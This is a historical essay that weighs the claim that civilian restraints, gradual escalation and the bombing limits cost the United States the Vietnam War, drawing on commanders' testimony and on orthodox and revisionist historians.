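# The "one hand tied behind our back" critique of the Vietnam War and the rejection of limited war

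## Limited war and the limits set in Vietnam

The "one hand tied behind our back" critique holds that the United States had the strength to win the Vietnam War but that its political leaders forbade the military to use it. Many American officers and some historians take this view. They blame the defeat on the limits that President Lyndon Johnson and his civilian advisers placed on bombing and ground operations, rather than on the enemy's skill or faults in American strategy. Later administrations built parts of the argument into their conditions for sending troops into combat. It now also bears on AI systems that draft military plans, because those systems have to work within limits that politicians set.

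The critique is right only if four claims are all true. The limits must have ruled out a decisive option. That option must have been able to break the North Vietnamese government's ability or will to go on fighting. It must not have brought on an intolerable wider war, above all with China or the Soviet Union. And South Vietnam, the state the Americans were defending, must have been able to survive afterwards. Historians also disagree about the war more broadly. Kort (2017), in *The Vietnam War in History*, sorts them into orthodox historians, who think the intervention was a mistake and the war unwinnable, and revisionists, who defend the intervention and think the United States could have succeeded.

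### What makes a war limited

A limited war is one in which a state deliberately restricts its aims, its means or the area of fighting, though it could do more, so a country that holds back only because it has run out of shells is not fighting one. A restraint here means a limit on military action that a state's own political leaders impose beyond what law or capability requires. An order not to attack an enemy airfield is a restraint, but a ban on deliberately attacking a working hospital is not, because the laws of war already forbid such attacks.

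The line between limited and total war is blurry. Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, points out that Allied commanders in Italy and Burma during the Second World War also had to fight with fewer resources because their governments wanted them elsewhere. A war can also be limited for only one side, as in Vietnam, where the United States restricted its effort while North Vietnam fought to take over the whole country.

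Limited wars are old, but nuclear weapons gave American leaders a new reason to keep wars limited. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, any war that drew it in might end in a nuclear exchange. If the United States wanted to resist a communist attack, it had to do so without setting off a nuclear war, as it first tried to do in Korea.

### Korea and "never again"

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. American and allied forces under General Douglas MacArthur, fighting for the United Nations, drove the invaders back and pushed on towards the Chinese border. In October China sent in its army and forced them to retreat. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China. President Harry Truman refused, and in April 1951 he dismissed MacArthur.

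Truman explained himself that night in a speech, published in Teaching American History's *Report to the American People on Korea* (1951). He said the purpose in Korea was to prevent a third world war. Bombing Manchuria, the Chinese region across the border, or helping the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan land on the mainland would, he said, run a grave risk of starting one. He called the American effort a "limited war", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Truman's War* credits the Korean War with bringing that term into military usage.

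MacArthur (1951) had put the opposite view in a letter to a Republican congressman that March, *Message from General Douglas MacArthur to Congressman Joseph Martin*: "There is no substitute for victory." In his April speech to Congress, *General Douglas MacArthur Defends His Conduct in the War in Korea*, he argued that no one in his right mind would send American ground troops into China. But he wanted a naval blockade of the Chinese coast, a tighter economic blockade, free air reconnaissance over Manchuria, and an end to the enemy's sanctuary north of the Yalu, the border river. A sanctuary is territory from which an enemy operates and which one's own forces may not attack. Much of the quarrel was over the likely consequences of such measures. Truman's administration estimated that they could bring the Soviet Union into the war, and MacArthur was willing to take them.

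*Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina* (Petraeus, 1987) recounts that pilots in the Korean War could bomb only the southern half of the Yalu bridges and could not chase enemy aircraft back to their bases in Manchuria. MacArthur called the rules "an enormous handicap, without precedent in military history", and of the other generals who directed the war, all but Matthew Ridgway joined his call for a military victory. A decade before American combat troops went to Vietnam, Vice Admiral C. Turner Joy, who had negotiated for the United Nations side in Korea, wrote that the limits had encouraged the enemy to keep fighting, weakened support at home and prolonged the war. These arguments make up most of the later critique of the Vietnam War.

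Officers drew two different lessons from the Korean War. Some, whom the political scientist Richard Betts called absolutists, thought it had shown that limiting a war was foolish. Others, whom he called pragmatists, accepted limits but doubted that the public would tolerate another long war, or that the Army, which had shrunk after Korea, could fight one in Asia without stripping Europe of troops. Both groups ended up giving presidents all-or-nothing advice. Journalists called the Army generals who felt this most strongly the Never-Again Club. These generals believed the United States should stay out of Southeast Asia unless it was ready for all-out war.

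The mood was first tested in 1954, when France was losing its own war in Vietnam and asked for American help at the besieged fortress of Dien Bien Phu. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of armed service heads, favoured air strikes. Ridgway, by then Army chief, answered that air and naval power could not win there and that victory would take seven to twelve divisions. President Dwight Eisenhower decided not to intervene. Petraeus doubts that the generals alone settled the matter, since Congress was unenthusiastic and Britain refused to join.

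### Force as bargaining

Eisenhower's administration relied on the threat of nuclear war and cut conventional forces. By 1955 the Army's budget had shrunk to half the Air Force's, according to *The Ia Drang Campaign 1965* (Schifferle, 1994), an Army officer's study of the first American ground campaign in Vietnam. The services fought one another over money throughout the decade, and civilians did most of the thinking about smaller wars. The political scientist Robert Osgood, in *Limited War* (1957), and the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), established the main ideas.

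Osgood argued that a limited war had a political object, to be reached by negotiation and compromise, and that fighting was one more instrument for reaching it. The armed forces therefore had to be "controllable and predictable instruments of national policy", in words that Rosen quotes, and take direction from Washington. Osgood expected the American public to dislike such wars but thought the country should adopt the strategy anyway. Schelling reached much the same view by studying bargaining. His theory dealt with threats and with how one party gets another to change its behaviour, and he wrote that it was "not concerned with the efficient application of violence".

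Applied to a war, the reasoning is roughly that a state strikes with a small part of its force and holds the rest back. The threat of further strikes gives the opponent a reason to settle, since it can still save its remaining ports, factories and cities. If the state destroyed everything in the first week, it would have nothing left to threaten. Each increase in force shows that the state is willing to go further, and each pause gives the opponent a chance to accept terms. The violence also stays low enough that the opponent's allies have no cause to join in.

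Gradualism means raising military pressure in small steps, with pauses, to persuade an opponent to settle. It works only if the opponent would rather accept a settlement on offer than endure the punishment still to come. Schifferle objects that coercion cannot work when no compromise is acceptable to both sides. Schifferle also argues that a strategist who trusts in the force still in reserve can always expect success next month, whatever has failed so far.

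President John F. Kennedy's administration took up these ideas from 1961 under the name "flexible response", and expanded the Army from eleven combat divisions to sixteen. But the Army's doctrine, as set out in its field manual, still defined the objective of military action as destroying the enemy's forces and will to fight, and did not mention gradualism. The officers who went to Vietnam had therefore trained for a different kind of war from the one their civilian superiors were preparing.

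### The American war, 1964 to 1975

American involvement began in February 1950 with a decision to help France against the Vietminh revolution. Herring's *America and Vietnam* describes how that involvement grew gradually from money and arms to combat troops. After France's defeat in 1954, Vietnam was divided into a communist North and an American-backed South. By 1964 the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas in the South directed by Hanoi, were gaining ground fast.

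In August 1964, after reported attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress authorised Johnson to use force. That November a working group under William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, set out three options. Option A continued the existing policy of aid, advisers and reprisals. Option B, "the full squeeze", meant bombing the North's bridges and industry, mining its harbours, and resisting negotiations until Hanoi gave way. Option C meant raising the pressure gradually while offering to stop and talk. Rosen considers Option C the closest to how Johnson conducted the war. Logevall's *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004) quotes the planners' term for the bombing, "graduated military pressure".

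Viet Cong attacks on American installations in February 1965 prompted Washington to put the plan into effect. Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of the North, began in March, and the first Marine combat units landed at Da Nang that month. By late 1967 Washington had authorised 525,000 troops. In the Tet Offensive of early 1968, communist forces attacked more than 100 cities and towns. They suffered very heavy losses, but confidence in Washington collapsed. Johnson stopped bombing most of the North at the end of March and all of it on 1 November.

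Richard Nixon, who took office in January 1969, withdrew the troops in stages and handed the ground war to the South Vietnamese army. He also lifted several of Johnson's limits. American troops crossed into Cambodia in 1970, and South Vietnamese troops entered Laos with American air support in 1971. When North Vietnam invaded the South in 1972, Nixon resumed full-scale bombing of the North and mined its ports. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial* covers these campaigns, known as Linebacker. The remaining American forces left Vietnam under the Paris agreement of January 1973. Saigon fell in April 1975, after more than 58,000 Americans had died in the war.

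### The restraints and the reasons for them

From the start, the Joint Chiefs wanted something closer to Option B. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3*, a volume of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, records their argument that only a dramatic and forceful blow would move Hanoi. Most civilian officials preferred to increase pressure step by step, and they largely prevailed. The following were the main restraints of the Johnson years, with the reasons officials gave for them, some in public and some only in memoranda or afterwards.

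- Washington approved targets in the North. Johnson later said that this kept the war in his own hands and left him time to ease off if China threatened to retaliate.
- Aircraft needed special permission to strike close to Hanoi, the port of Haiphong or the Chinese border. These buffer zones were there to spare civilians and to keep stray bombs off Soviet ships and Chinese territory.
- The bombing rose gradually, because, as the Pentagon official John McNaughton put it, Option C left the United States free "at any time to proceed or not, to escalate or not".
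- Johnson paused the bombing several times to give diplomacy an opening. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara urged one such pause in late 1965, as the chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* notes, and the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1964–1968, Volume III, Vietnam, June–December 1965* pairs it with a peace initiative.
- American troops would not invade the North. Johnson feared that China would intervene, as it had in Korea, and The Wilson Quarterly's *Lessons* (1983) adds that CIA estimates of 1965 to 1967 expected this only if the United States did invade.
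- Apart from small raiding and reconnaissance parties, ground troops stayed out of Laos and Cambodia, through which Hanoi moved men and supplies. Officials cited the formal neutrality of both countries and the danger of widening the war.
- Troop numbers had a ceiling, though a moving one. McNamara reckoned in 1961 that anything above 208,000 men would cut into the defence of Europe; the real limit turned out to be whatever Johnson could send without mobilising the reserves.
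- Johnson refused a general call-up of those reserves. He wanted no war fever at home that might force him to escalate or threaten his domestic programme.

Officials worried throughout about how their actions would look. Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online* records that in mid-1965 they took care to keep the bombing of the North and the sending of troops to the South from looking like preparation for an invasion. Johnson knew what he was asking of the public, and in his 1967 State of the Union address he wondered whether the nation had the staying power for a very costly war "when the objective is limited" (quoted in Friedman, 1999, *Congress, the President, and the Battle of Ideas*).

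### Rosen's objection

Rosen, who worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense when he wrote his 1982 article, did not want to remove the limits or give the military a free hand. He doubted that the full-scale bombing the Joint Chiefs proposed would have ended the war on good terms. He criticized Osgood and Schelling for writing a theory of limited war that left out the fighting. He argued that the terrain and the enemy are unfamiliar in every small war, so an army has to learn on the spot how to fight there, and that a government cannot keep signalling resolve if it keeps losing on the battlefield.

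He found the neglect in the documents. In November 1964 Walt Rostow, the State Department's chief planner, complained to McNamara that officials were giving too much thought to the damage they would do in the North and not enough to "the signal we wish to send". McNaughton tried at the last moment to replace the Marines bound for Da Nang with a lighter airborne brigade, apparently because heavy units would suggest that the Americans had come to stay. Late in March 1965 Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, cabled to ask what the arriving troops were supposed to do. Taylor got no answer, and within weeks Johnson had authorised 82,000 troops.

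Rosen argues that Johnson's government avoided two large decisions, what the mission was and how much to spend on it, and compensated by meddling in small ones. By 1968 General William Westmoreland, the commander in South Vietnam, needed special authorisation to use anti-personnel artillery rounds to defend the base at Khe Sanh. When Johnson finally held firm on a troop ceiling, Westmoreland disliked it, but the clear limit helped him plan, and he drew up a serious programme to build up the South Vietnamese army. Rosen therefore recommends that political leaders set the mission and the resources, then leave commanders free to solve the military problem within those limits.

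The documents show that officials talked in terms of signals, but not that they got the idea from the theorists' books. Rosen himself writes that the limited-war attitude "contributed to, if it did not cause" the muddle, and he notes that officials in Washington had discussed patrols and village security in practical detail in 1961 and 1962. He attributes the later change partly to the more senior people who became involved as the war grew, and who knew limited-war theory but not military strategy. The talk of signals grew as the stakes did, which fits just as well with the simpler explanation that signalling was easy and put off a choice Johnson did not want to make. Schifferle goes further on the ground war in the South, concluding that civilian leaders and the Joint Chiefs supervised Westmoreland too little, and that Westmoreland's strategy of attrition had no link to the limited aim it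 was meant to serve.

### Where the phrase comes from

"With one hand tied behind one's back" is an ordinary idiom, and its first use about Vietnam is uncertain. Wiktionary's *with one hand tied behind one's back* defines it as either "easily" or "hampered by factors outside one's control". The complaint is older than its association with Vietnam, as MacArthur's "enormous handicap" shows. In August 1967, a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis used a similar image in a report on the bombing, describing American airpower as "shackled". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012) pairs this description with Johnson's boast that the airmen "can't even bomb an outhouse without my approval".

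On 16 January 1991, as the air war against Iraq began, President George H. W. Bush promised that it would not be another Vietnam and that American troops would not have to fight "with one hand tied behind their back" (Bush 1991, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*). He repeated the pledge during the war, this time preceded by "Never again", the older slogan from Korea.

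## The case made by commanders and revisionist historians

### The Senate hearings of August 1967

Senior officers put their case to the public during the war. In the summer of 1967, newspapers reported that officials in Washington were considering reducing or ending the bombing of North Vietnam. The Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by John Stennis, held hearings on how well the bombing was working. It heard ten generals and admirals, including all five members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and one civilian, Defense Secretary McNamara. The subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) came out on 31 August, two days after the last witness testified.

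The officers complained first about targets. In 1966 American aircraft struck only 22 of the 242 fixed targets on the Joint Chiefs' list, and fewer than one flight in a hundred went against such targets. Most of the rest attacked roads, railways and other supply routes well to the south, while the bridges, repair shops and depots around Hanoi and Haiphong were left almost untouched. Gradualism had also given North Vietnam time to disperse its fuel, build up reserve stocks and assemble formidable air defences, and more than 660 American planes had been lost over the North. The subcommittee heard that during a four-day bombing pause at the lunar new year in early 1967, North Vietnam moved supplies that would have taken at least 38 days to move under attack.

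By then Johnson had relaxed many of the limits. On 8 August, the day before the first witness appeared, Washington released more targets, including some in the buffer zone along the Chinese border. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b* titles its account of these weeks "Senator Stennis Forces an Escalation". By 25 August the military's list held 427 targets. The Joint Chiefs wanted to strike 359 of them and Washington had authorised 302, leaving 57 in dispute. McNamara said that nobody had shown these to be worth American lives. General Wallace Greene, the Marine commandant, answered that "the key targets have not even yet been hit". Gerald Ford, then leader of the House Republicans, promptly took up the dispute, observing in *Statement of Rep. Gerald R. Ford* (1967) that McNamara seemed at odds with all the top military witnesses and with the president's recent decisions.

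Every military witness called closing the port of Haiphong the most important step left to take in the North. By McNamara's figures, the port took in perhaps 4,700 of the 5,800 tons that North Vietnam imported each day. McNamara replied that Hanoi used the port because it was convenient, and that enough could come overland from China to keep up the fighting in the South. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and oversaw the air war, had seen studies that reached the same conclusion about the roads and railways, but he said, "I frankly do not believe it."

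General John McConnell, the Air Force chief, testified that fewer Americans would probably have died in the South if Washington had not restricted the bombing of the North. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said he had seen no evidence for this from any agency, and considerable evidence against it.

The subcommittee sided with the officers because their professional judgment was unanimous and the war was going badly. Its claims for bombing were fairly modest. It wrote that nobody had ever expected to stop infiltration completely, and that the air war was no substitute for the ground war. It called the possible Soviet or Chinese reaction to closing Haiphong "a serious and legitimate question", but did not try to answer it and urged the government to take whatever risks the job required. The hearings therefore bear mainly on the first two of the four claims, that the limits ruled out a decisive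 option and that this option would have worked. They hardly bear on the danger of a wider war or the survival of South Vietnam.

That August, the officers were also arguing against both a bombing halt and the limits on the bombing. To oppose a halt, they had to show that the bombing was already doing a great deal, and McConnell said that without it the United States might have needed 800,000 more troops. They also had to show that the bombing could have done far more without the limits. Both claims could be true, but the second was much harder to show because nobody had tried lifting the limits.

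### Sharp, Westmoreland and Reagan

Sharp retired in 1968 and published *Strategy for Defeat* ten years later. His verdict, which dimarcol quotes in *Air War Vietnam*, was that "our airpower did not fail us; it was the decision makers." He argued that the decisive mistake was to escalate the air war gradually. In a passage that Kort quotes, he wrote that the United States had raised the pressure "in a series of nibbles", which let North Vietnam build its defences and foresee every move. He thought it folly to send troops into combat and then withhold the means of an early victory. He wanted to use the full weight of American air power against Hanoi and Haiphong from the start, and Kirkus Reviews (1978) reports that he offered Nixon's bombing of December 1972 as proof.

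Sharp had earlier written more mildly. In his official report of 1968, he described the air campaign as vigorous and unremitting, though highly selective, and said that the bombing pauses had brought "some temporary military disadvantages". An admiral has reasons to be tactful in an official report, and Sharp's 1967 testimony clearly shows that he objected to the restrictions at the time. But he treated them as the reason for the defeat only after it had happened.

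Maxwell Taylor's change of mind is better evidence against gradualism, because he had been its most important military supporter. As chairman of the Joint Chiefs and then ambassador in Saigon, he had backed gradually increasing pressure. In his 1972 memoir, *Swords and Plowshares*, he conceded that a method meant to reduce the risk of a larger war had "ended by assuring a prolonged war", which carried the same risk. It had also sacrificed surprise and concentration of force. Kort traces the original confidence in gradualism partly to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when Kennedy's advisers thought measured pressure had made Moscow back down. Cyrus Vance, a senior Pentagon official at the time, later said they had expected the same result in Vietnam. But the Soviet Union could withdraw its missiles from Cuba without giving up anything it had been fighting for, while the United States was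 asking North Vietnam to give up unifying the country.

General Westmoreland's memoir, *A Soldier Reports* (1976), is mostly about the ground war. In April 1967 he asked Johnson for a limited call-up of the reserves, hoping for permission to advance into Laos and possibly Cambodia, and to land troops on the coast just north of the demilitarised zone between North and South Vietnam. He writes that the plan failed because Johnson was unwilling to mobilise the reserves, and that a second plan failed for the same reason in the spring of 1968.

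One passage in the same memoir is awkward for the critique. Westmoreland quotes Napoleon's rule that a general ordered to carry out a plan he thinks ruinous must resign. He explains that he stayed because, despite his problems with Washington, he believed that "success eventually would be ours". His 1965 campaign plan was also hopeful. It allowed until the end of that year to halt the losses and half of 1966 to go on the offensive. If the enemy still persisted, another twelve to eighteen months might be enough to defeat him. The war would then have ended around the end of 1967, with American troops staying inside South Vietnam throughout. Westmoreland therefore wanted the limits lifted, but while he was fighting he did not think they made victory impossible.

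Ronald Reagan gave the best-known political version of the argument in a speech to the Veterans of Foreign Wars in August 1980. Then the Republican candidate for president, he called the war a noble cause and promised never again to ask young men to fight "a war our government is afraid to let them win". The officers of 1967 had said that their civilian superiors misjudged the risks. By calling the government "afraid", Reagan turned that criticism into a charge of cowardice, and he assumed that the war could have been won.

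### Summers and the plan to seal off the South

In *On Strategy*, the best-known military history in this tradition, Colonel Harry Summers disagrees with Reagan about who was to blame. Summers had fought in Korea and Vietnam, and the Army War College published his book in 1981 and gave it to its students. It opens with a conversation he had in Hanoi in April 1975, a few days before Saigon fell. When Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel that the Americans had never lost on the battlefield, the colonel replied, "That may be so, but it is also irrelevant."

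Summers uses Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, to explain how an army can win its battles and lose the war. Clausewitz separated preparing for war, which means raising, equipping and supplying forces, from war proper, which means using them for a political end. Summers thinks McNamara's Pentagon was good at preparing for war and mistook that for waging it. In his account, civilians had worked out why the country should fight and what it should fight with, but the generals had not done their job of working out how.

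Summers then applies a distinction between strategy and tactics from a German manual of the 1890s. A country can attack or defend in the war as a whole, and separately attack or defend in its battles. According to the manual, a country that attacks in its battles but only defends in the war as a whole will win victories "without general results for the campaign or war". Summers says this was the American position. Washington wanted to preserve South Vietnam and had ruled out conquering the North, which made the war defensive. Westmoreland's search-and-destroy operations, in which troops hunted enemy units through the countryside, felt like an offensive but could not end the war.

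North Vietnam was on the offensive throughout the war because it aimed to conquer the South, but it fought defensively whenever that suited it. In Summers's account, the Viet Cong guerrillas were a screen that kept American and South Vietnamese troops scattered across the country using few resources, while Hanoi held most of its regular army in the North, where no ground attack could reach it. As evidence, he notes that the war continued after the Tet Offensive of 1968 virtually destroyed the Viet Cong, and that seventeen regular divisions, not guerrillas, took Saigon in 1975. That final offensive began at the highland town of Ban Me Thuot, where nearly three North Vietnamese divisions attacked one South Vietnamese regiment and some local militia.

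If the guerrillas were secondary, the Army should have concentrated on North Vietnam. Summers takes his alternative plan from General Bruce Palmer, a former deputy commander of the Army in Vietnam, who described it at the War College in 1977. Palmer would have put two American, two South Korean and one South Vietnamese division along the demilitarised zone. Three more American divisions would have extended the line west across Laos to the Thai border, closing the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths Hanoi used to supply its forces in the South. Another American division would have stabilised the central highlands and the area around Saigon. The Marines would have waited offshore or in reserve, so that Hanoi had to keep troops on its own coast, and the Navy would have tightened its blockade. Behind this line, the South Vietnamese would have dealt with the guerrillas, as the South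 Koreans had dealt with their own internal enemies after 1950.

Palmer believed that this would have taken four fewer divisions than the ten and two-thirds the United States sent. It needed no invasion of the North, and he thought it needed no call-up of the reserves. American casualties would have been lower because the enemy would have had to attack prepared positions. General Cao Van Vien, who led the South Vietnamese general staff, had proposed a similar plan in 1965 to fortify a line from Dong Ha, near the coast, to Savannakhet on the Lao-Thai border. He compared it to turning off the tap on a water tank. The Joint Chiefs proposed a related plan that August, which McNamara and Johnson neither approved nor rejected.

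Summers and Palmer considered the ban on ground troops in Laos the decisive restraint. Their plan is the most careful version of the critique, because it accepts the ban on invading North Vietnam and so avoids the most likely cause of a war with China. It has other difficulties. Westmoreland made his own drive into Laos conditional on a reserve call-up, which Palmer said was unnecessary, so they disagreed about what the operation required. The Joint Chiefs' version covered Cambodia and the coast as well as Laos. A line that stopped at the Thai border would have left Cambodia's seaports open unless the Navy blockaded a neutral country. Palmer also predicted that the Viet Cong would "wither on the vine" once the line was in place, but their insurgency had brought South Vietnam close to collapse by early 1965. The conquest of 1975 does not settle whether he was right, because the guerrillas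 had already suffered the losses of Tet.

The line would not have ended the war either. Palmer admitted that it might have brought some of the long-term burdens of Korea, where American troops stayed after the armistice to guard the border. Hanoi could have waited for the Americans to tire of holding the line.

Summers places much of the blame on the Army. He writes that the usual complaint about political interference is "off the mark" and that the real trouble was the lack of a coherent military strategy, for which the generals "share a large burden of responsibility". They underestimated North Vietnam, assumed that any strategy would do, and never forced the issue. In The Wilson Quarterly he argued that the Joint Chiefs should have quietly threatened to resign in early 1965 unless Johnson let them cut the Ho Chi Minh Trail. If that failed, they could have taken the dispute to the public.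 *On Strategy* cites the historian Herbert Schandler, who found no sign that any of them had threatened to resign or even considered it.

### Other restraints, other culprits

Revisionist historians agree most readily in criticizing gradualism, the policy of slowly raising military pressure on North Vietnam. Phillip Davidson, Westmoreland's chief of intelligence from 1967 and later a historian of the war, thought it the decisive error because it gave Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's leading general, the long war he wanted in order to wear down American patience. Davidson also says that Hanoi read the signals the policy was meant to send as weakness. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer and historian, adds that the limited raids of 1964 and 1965 were meant as a message, but Hanoi took them as acts of war. It responded by sending whole divisions south, and Johnson then had to commit the ground troops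 that the raids were supposed to make unnecessary.

C. Dale Walton's *The Myth of Inevitable U.S. Defeat in Vietnam* (2002) mainly argues that Washington had "numerous roads to victory" and took none of them. It also criticises the air campaign for avoiding the targets that mattered. *Formula for Failure in Vietnam*, by William Hamilton, a former infantry officer who served in Vietnam, blames the Johnson administration for failing to seal off the battlefield from Chinese and Soviet supplies and for leaving the enemy safe bases in Laos, Cambodia and parts of the North.

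Mark Moyar's *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), among the most ambitious revisionist histories, argues that Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam's president from 1955, was an effective nationalist leader, and that the worst American mistake was encouraging the coup in which his generals killed him in November 1963. Moyar also faults Johnson for keeping ground troops out of Laos and North Vietnam, and doubts that China would have fought over it. But his central charge has little to do with military restraints, since the coup took place more than a year before Rolling Thunder began.

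Andrew Krepinevich, also a serving Army officer when he wrote, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Summers, arguing in *The Army and Vietnam* (1986) that the Army had fought too conventionally. It had prepared to fight the Soviet army in Europe with large units and heavy firepower, and it used the same methods in a country where the enemy lived among the villagers. He thought it should have focused on protecting the population and breaking the guerrillas' hold on the countryside. Westmoreland had wide freedom to choose his methods inside South Vietnam, and he chose search and destroy. On this view, a drive into Laos would have let the Army repeat the same mistake over a larger area.

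Summers and Krepinevich could both be partly right, since Hanoi used guerrillas and regular divisions together. But their remedies required the same troops. A division dug in along a road in Laos could not also guard villages in the Mekong delta, so the South Vietnamese would have had to guard them alone, as Palmer assumed they could.

### Was the war won after 1968?

Lewis Sorley, a former Army officer turned historian, thinks the Army did change its methods and that the new ones worked. His *A Better War* (1999) describes how General Creighton Abrams, who took over from Westmoreland in mid-1968, treated battle, village security and the training of South Vietnamese forces as one war. The Ashbrook Center's *The Vietnam War* summarises Sorley's view that the allies had essentially created the conditions in which South Vietnam could survive, provided that American air, naval and intelligence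 support continued. The United States then withdrew that support. If Sorley is right, the war was lost because Congress cut aid and barred American forces from returning to the fight between 1973 and 1975, not because of the limits of the Johnson years.

Gian Gentile, an Army colonel and historian, replied to Sorley in a review for *The National Interest*, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *The Better War that Never Was* (2012). He wrote that the better war "exists mostly in the minds of misguided historians and agenda-driven pundits". Gentile thinks the United States could have won by staying for generations with a national will like that of the Second World War, but that it was never going to do so for Vietnam. In his view, Westmoreland's real failure was not seeing this, and no change of general or tactics could have made up for it.

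The timing of the village programme also weakens Sorley's case. CORDS, the organisation that ran it, began work in May 1967 under Westmoreland, a year before Abrams took command. By the end of 1969 it had grown to about 6,500 military and 1,100 civilian advisers. Summers credits it with real progress but adds that it taught the South Vietnamese to rely on Americans. *US Military Strategy in the Nixon Era* likewise finds that gains in the villages seemed to deepen Saigon's dependence on American aid, and that progress in handing over the war brought louder calls for American troops to leave. Sorley concedes much of this by making his argument conditional on continued American support. He and Gentile disagree less about what South Vietnam needed than about whether Americans could reasonably have been expected to keep providing it.

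### Four claims about one option

The revisionists' disagreements matter because the four claims must all be true of the same option. A defender of the critique cannot cite the bombing of Hanoi to show that Washington forbade something powerful, then cite Palmer's line in Laos to show that the risk of war with China was small.

Each option has a weakness. An invasion of North Vietnam would have been the most likely to break Hanoi's ability to fight, but also the most likely to bring in China. Unrestricted bombing with Haiphong closed would have been less provocative than an invasion, although Soviet ships used the port. McNamara doubted that the bombing and closure would stop the war in the South. Palmer's line would have carried the smallest risk of a wider war but put the least pressure on Hanoi to give up. Every option also depends on the fourth claim. If the South Vietnamese state could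 not have survived on its own, these options would only have delayed its fall or committed American troops to support it indefinitely.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives the first of the four claims for one option an 80 per cent chance of being true, and each later claim an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent, so the reader should think the whole argument more likely wrong than right, even though each step seems likely.

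Walton's many roads to victory are a fair answer to this, because only one of them had to work. If there were three options, each as promising as the first and independent of the others on the first three claims, the chance that at least one would have succeeded rises to about 71 per cent. But the options were not really independent, because they all faced the same government in Hanoi and relied on the same government in Saigon. Adding more options can never raise the total above the chance that South Vietnam would have survived, which is 80 per cent in this example. A reader who puts that chance at 30 per cent has to reject the critique, however effective the bombing might have been.

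In *The Strategic Folly and Moral Ambiguity of Limited War*, Hardwick (2019), a National Guard major, accepts the critique's practical lesson but not its history. He argues that a government should give its forces all the authority and resources they need or reconsider whether to fight. But he thinks that victory in Vietnam, if it was attainable at all, would have meant destroying the country and killing its people on a vast scale. He sees the war as a reason to stay out of such conflicts, whereas Sharp thought it could and should have been won.

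### The stab-in-the-back comparison

The historian Jeffrey Kimball, in *The Stab-in-the-Back Legend and the Vietnam War* (1988), compared arguments of this kind with a story that spread in Germany after the First World War. German nationalists falsely claimed that their army had never lost in the field and that socialists, Jews and civilian politicians had betrayed it at home. The army was in retreat by autumn 1918, and its own commanders had told the government to seek an armistice. Kimball saw an American counterpart in the claim that the armed forces could have won in Vietnam if civilian leaders, the press and the antiwar movement had not stopped them.

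Defenders of the critique can point out that the restraints in Vietnam were real. Johnson kept troops out of Laos, and Washington turned down targets that the Joint Chiefs wanted to hit. The officers also objected in 1967, well before anyone needed an excuse for defeat. Most of them accused civilians of bad judgment, not treason, and the Stennis subcommittee made a point of praising civilian control. Summers wrote in 1983 that few Army officers who had served in Vietnam believed that the press or the New Left had stabbed the military in the back. He found that older officers tended to blame McNamara and other civilians, while younger ones blamed Westmoreland and the senior generals.

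These answers defend Summers better than Reagan. The German story and the popular American one both start with an army that no enemy had beaten in battle, and both treat this as proof that somebody at home must have lost the war. The colonel in Hanoi had already explained why that does not follow. The critique's resemblance to a false story does not prove the critique false, but it is a reason to ask for evidence about what the enemy could have endured, which the German nationalists never produced.

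### How far the testimony reaches

At the 1967 hearings, the country's most senior officers said publicly that they wanted Haiphong closed and more targets released. Their testimony is good evidence of what they wanted. The memoirs are weaker evidence, because their writers knew how the war had ended and had reputations to defend. Gentile's review cites the British historian Richard Holmes, who found that within a few years First World War soldiers' memories "differed widely" from what had happened.

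The Stennis subcommittee gave too much weight to the officers' unanimity. All ten had trained in the same institutions and drew on the same intelligence, so their judgments were not independent. Their experience qualified them to judge whether aircraft could hit a bridge or mines could close a harbour, but it was much less help in predicting whether Hanoi's leaders would give up once the harbour was closed, what China would do, or whether the government in Saigon could govern. None of them had seen the campaign they were recommending, so on those points they were forecasting, as McNamara was.

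The argument between Sharp and McNamara over Haiphong was more practical. It depended on how many tons a day the roads and railways from China could carry, and how many tons the war in the South consumed. Nixon mined the harbour in May 1972, so there is evidence on at least that question.

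## The record of bombing and firepower

### How much force the United States used

The popular version of the critique goes beyond the dispute over the port of Haiphong and holds that the United States used too little of its strength. Isaacs (2017), in *Facts About the Vietnam War, Part I*, responds that American aircraft dropped more than seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia between 1964 and 1973, compared with 3.4 million tons dropped by all the Allies together in the Second World War. Isaacs, who covered the end of the war as a newspaper correspondent, adds that American forces used nearly 130,000 tons of ammunition a month in 1969, about three-fifths of it from the air. Communist forces' use peaked at about 1,000 tons a month in 1972.

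Other counts support the bomb total. *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2024), a chapter by the historian and former Air Force officer Mark Clodfelter, gives eight million tons. The figure given at a U.S. Senate hearing in the 1971–72 Congress, while the bombing was still going on, was 6,857,858 tons. The figures by country in Time's *The Staggering Cost of the War in Indochina* add up to about 6.6 million. The records are poor enough to mislead specialists. In *Making More Enemies than We Kill*, Kiernan and Owen (2015) explain that errors in a Pentagon database led them to put the tonnage for Cambodia at 2.7 million, which they later corrected to about 500,000. But even the lowest overall total is nearly twice the Allied figure.

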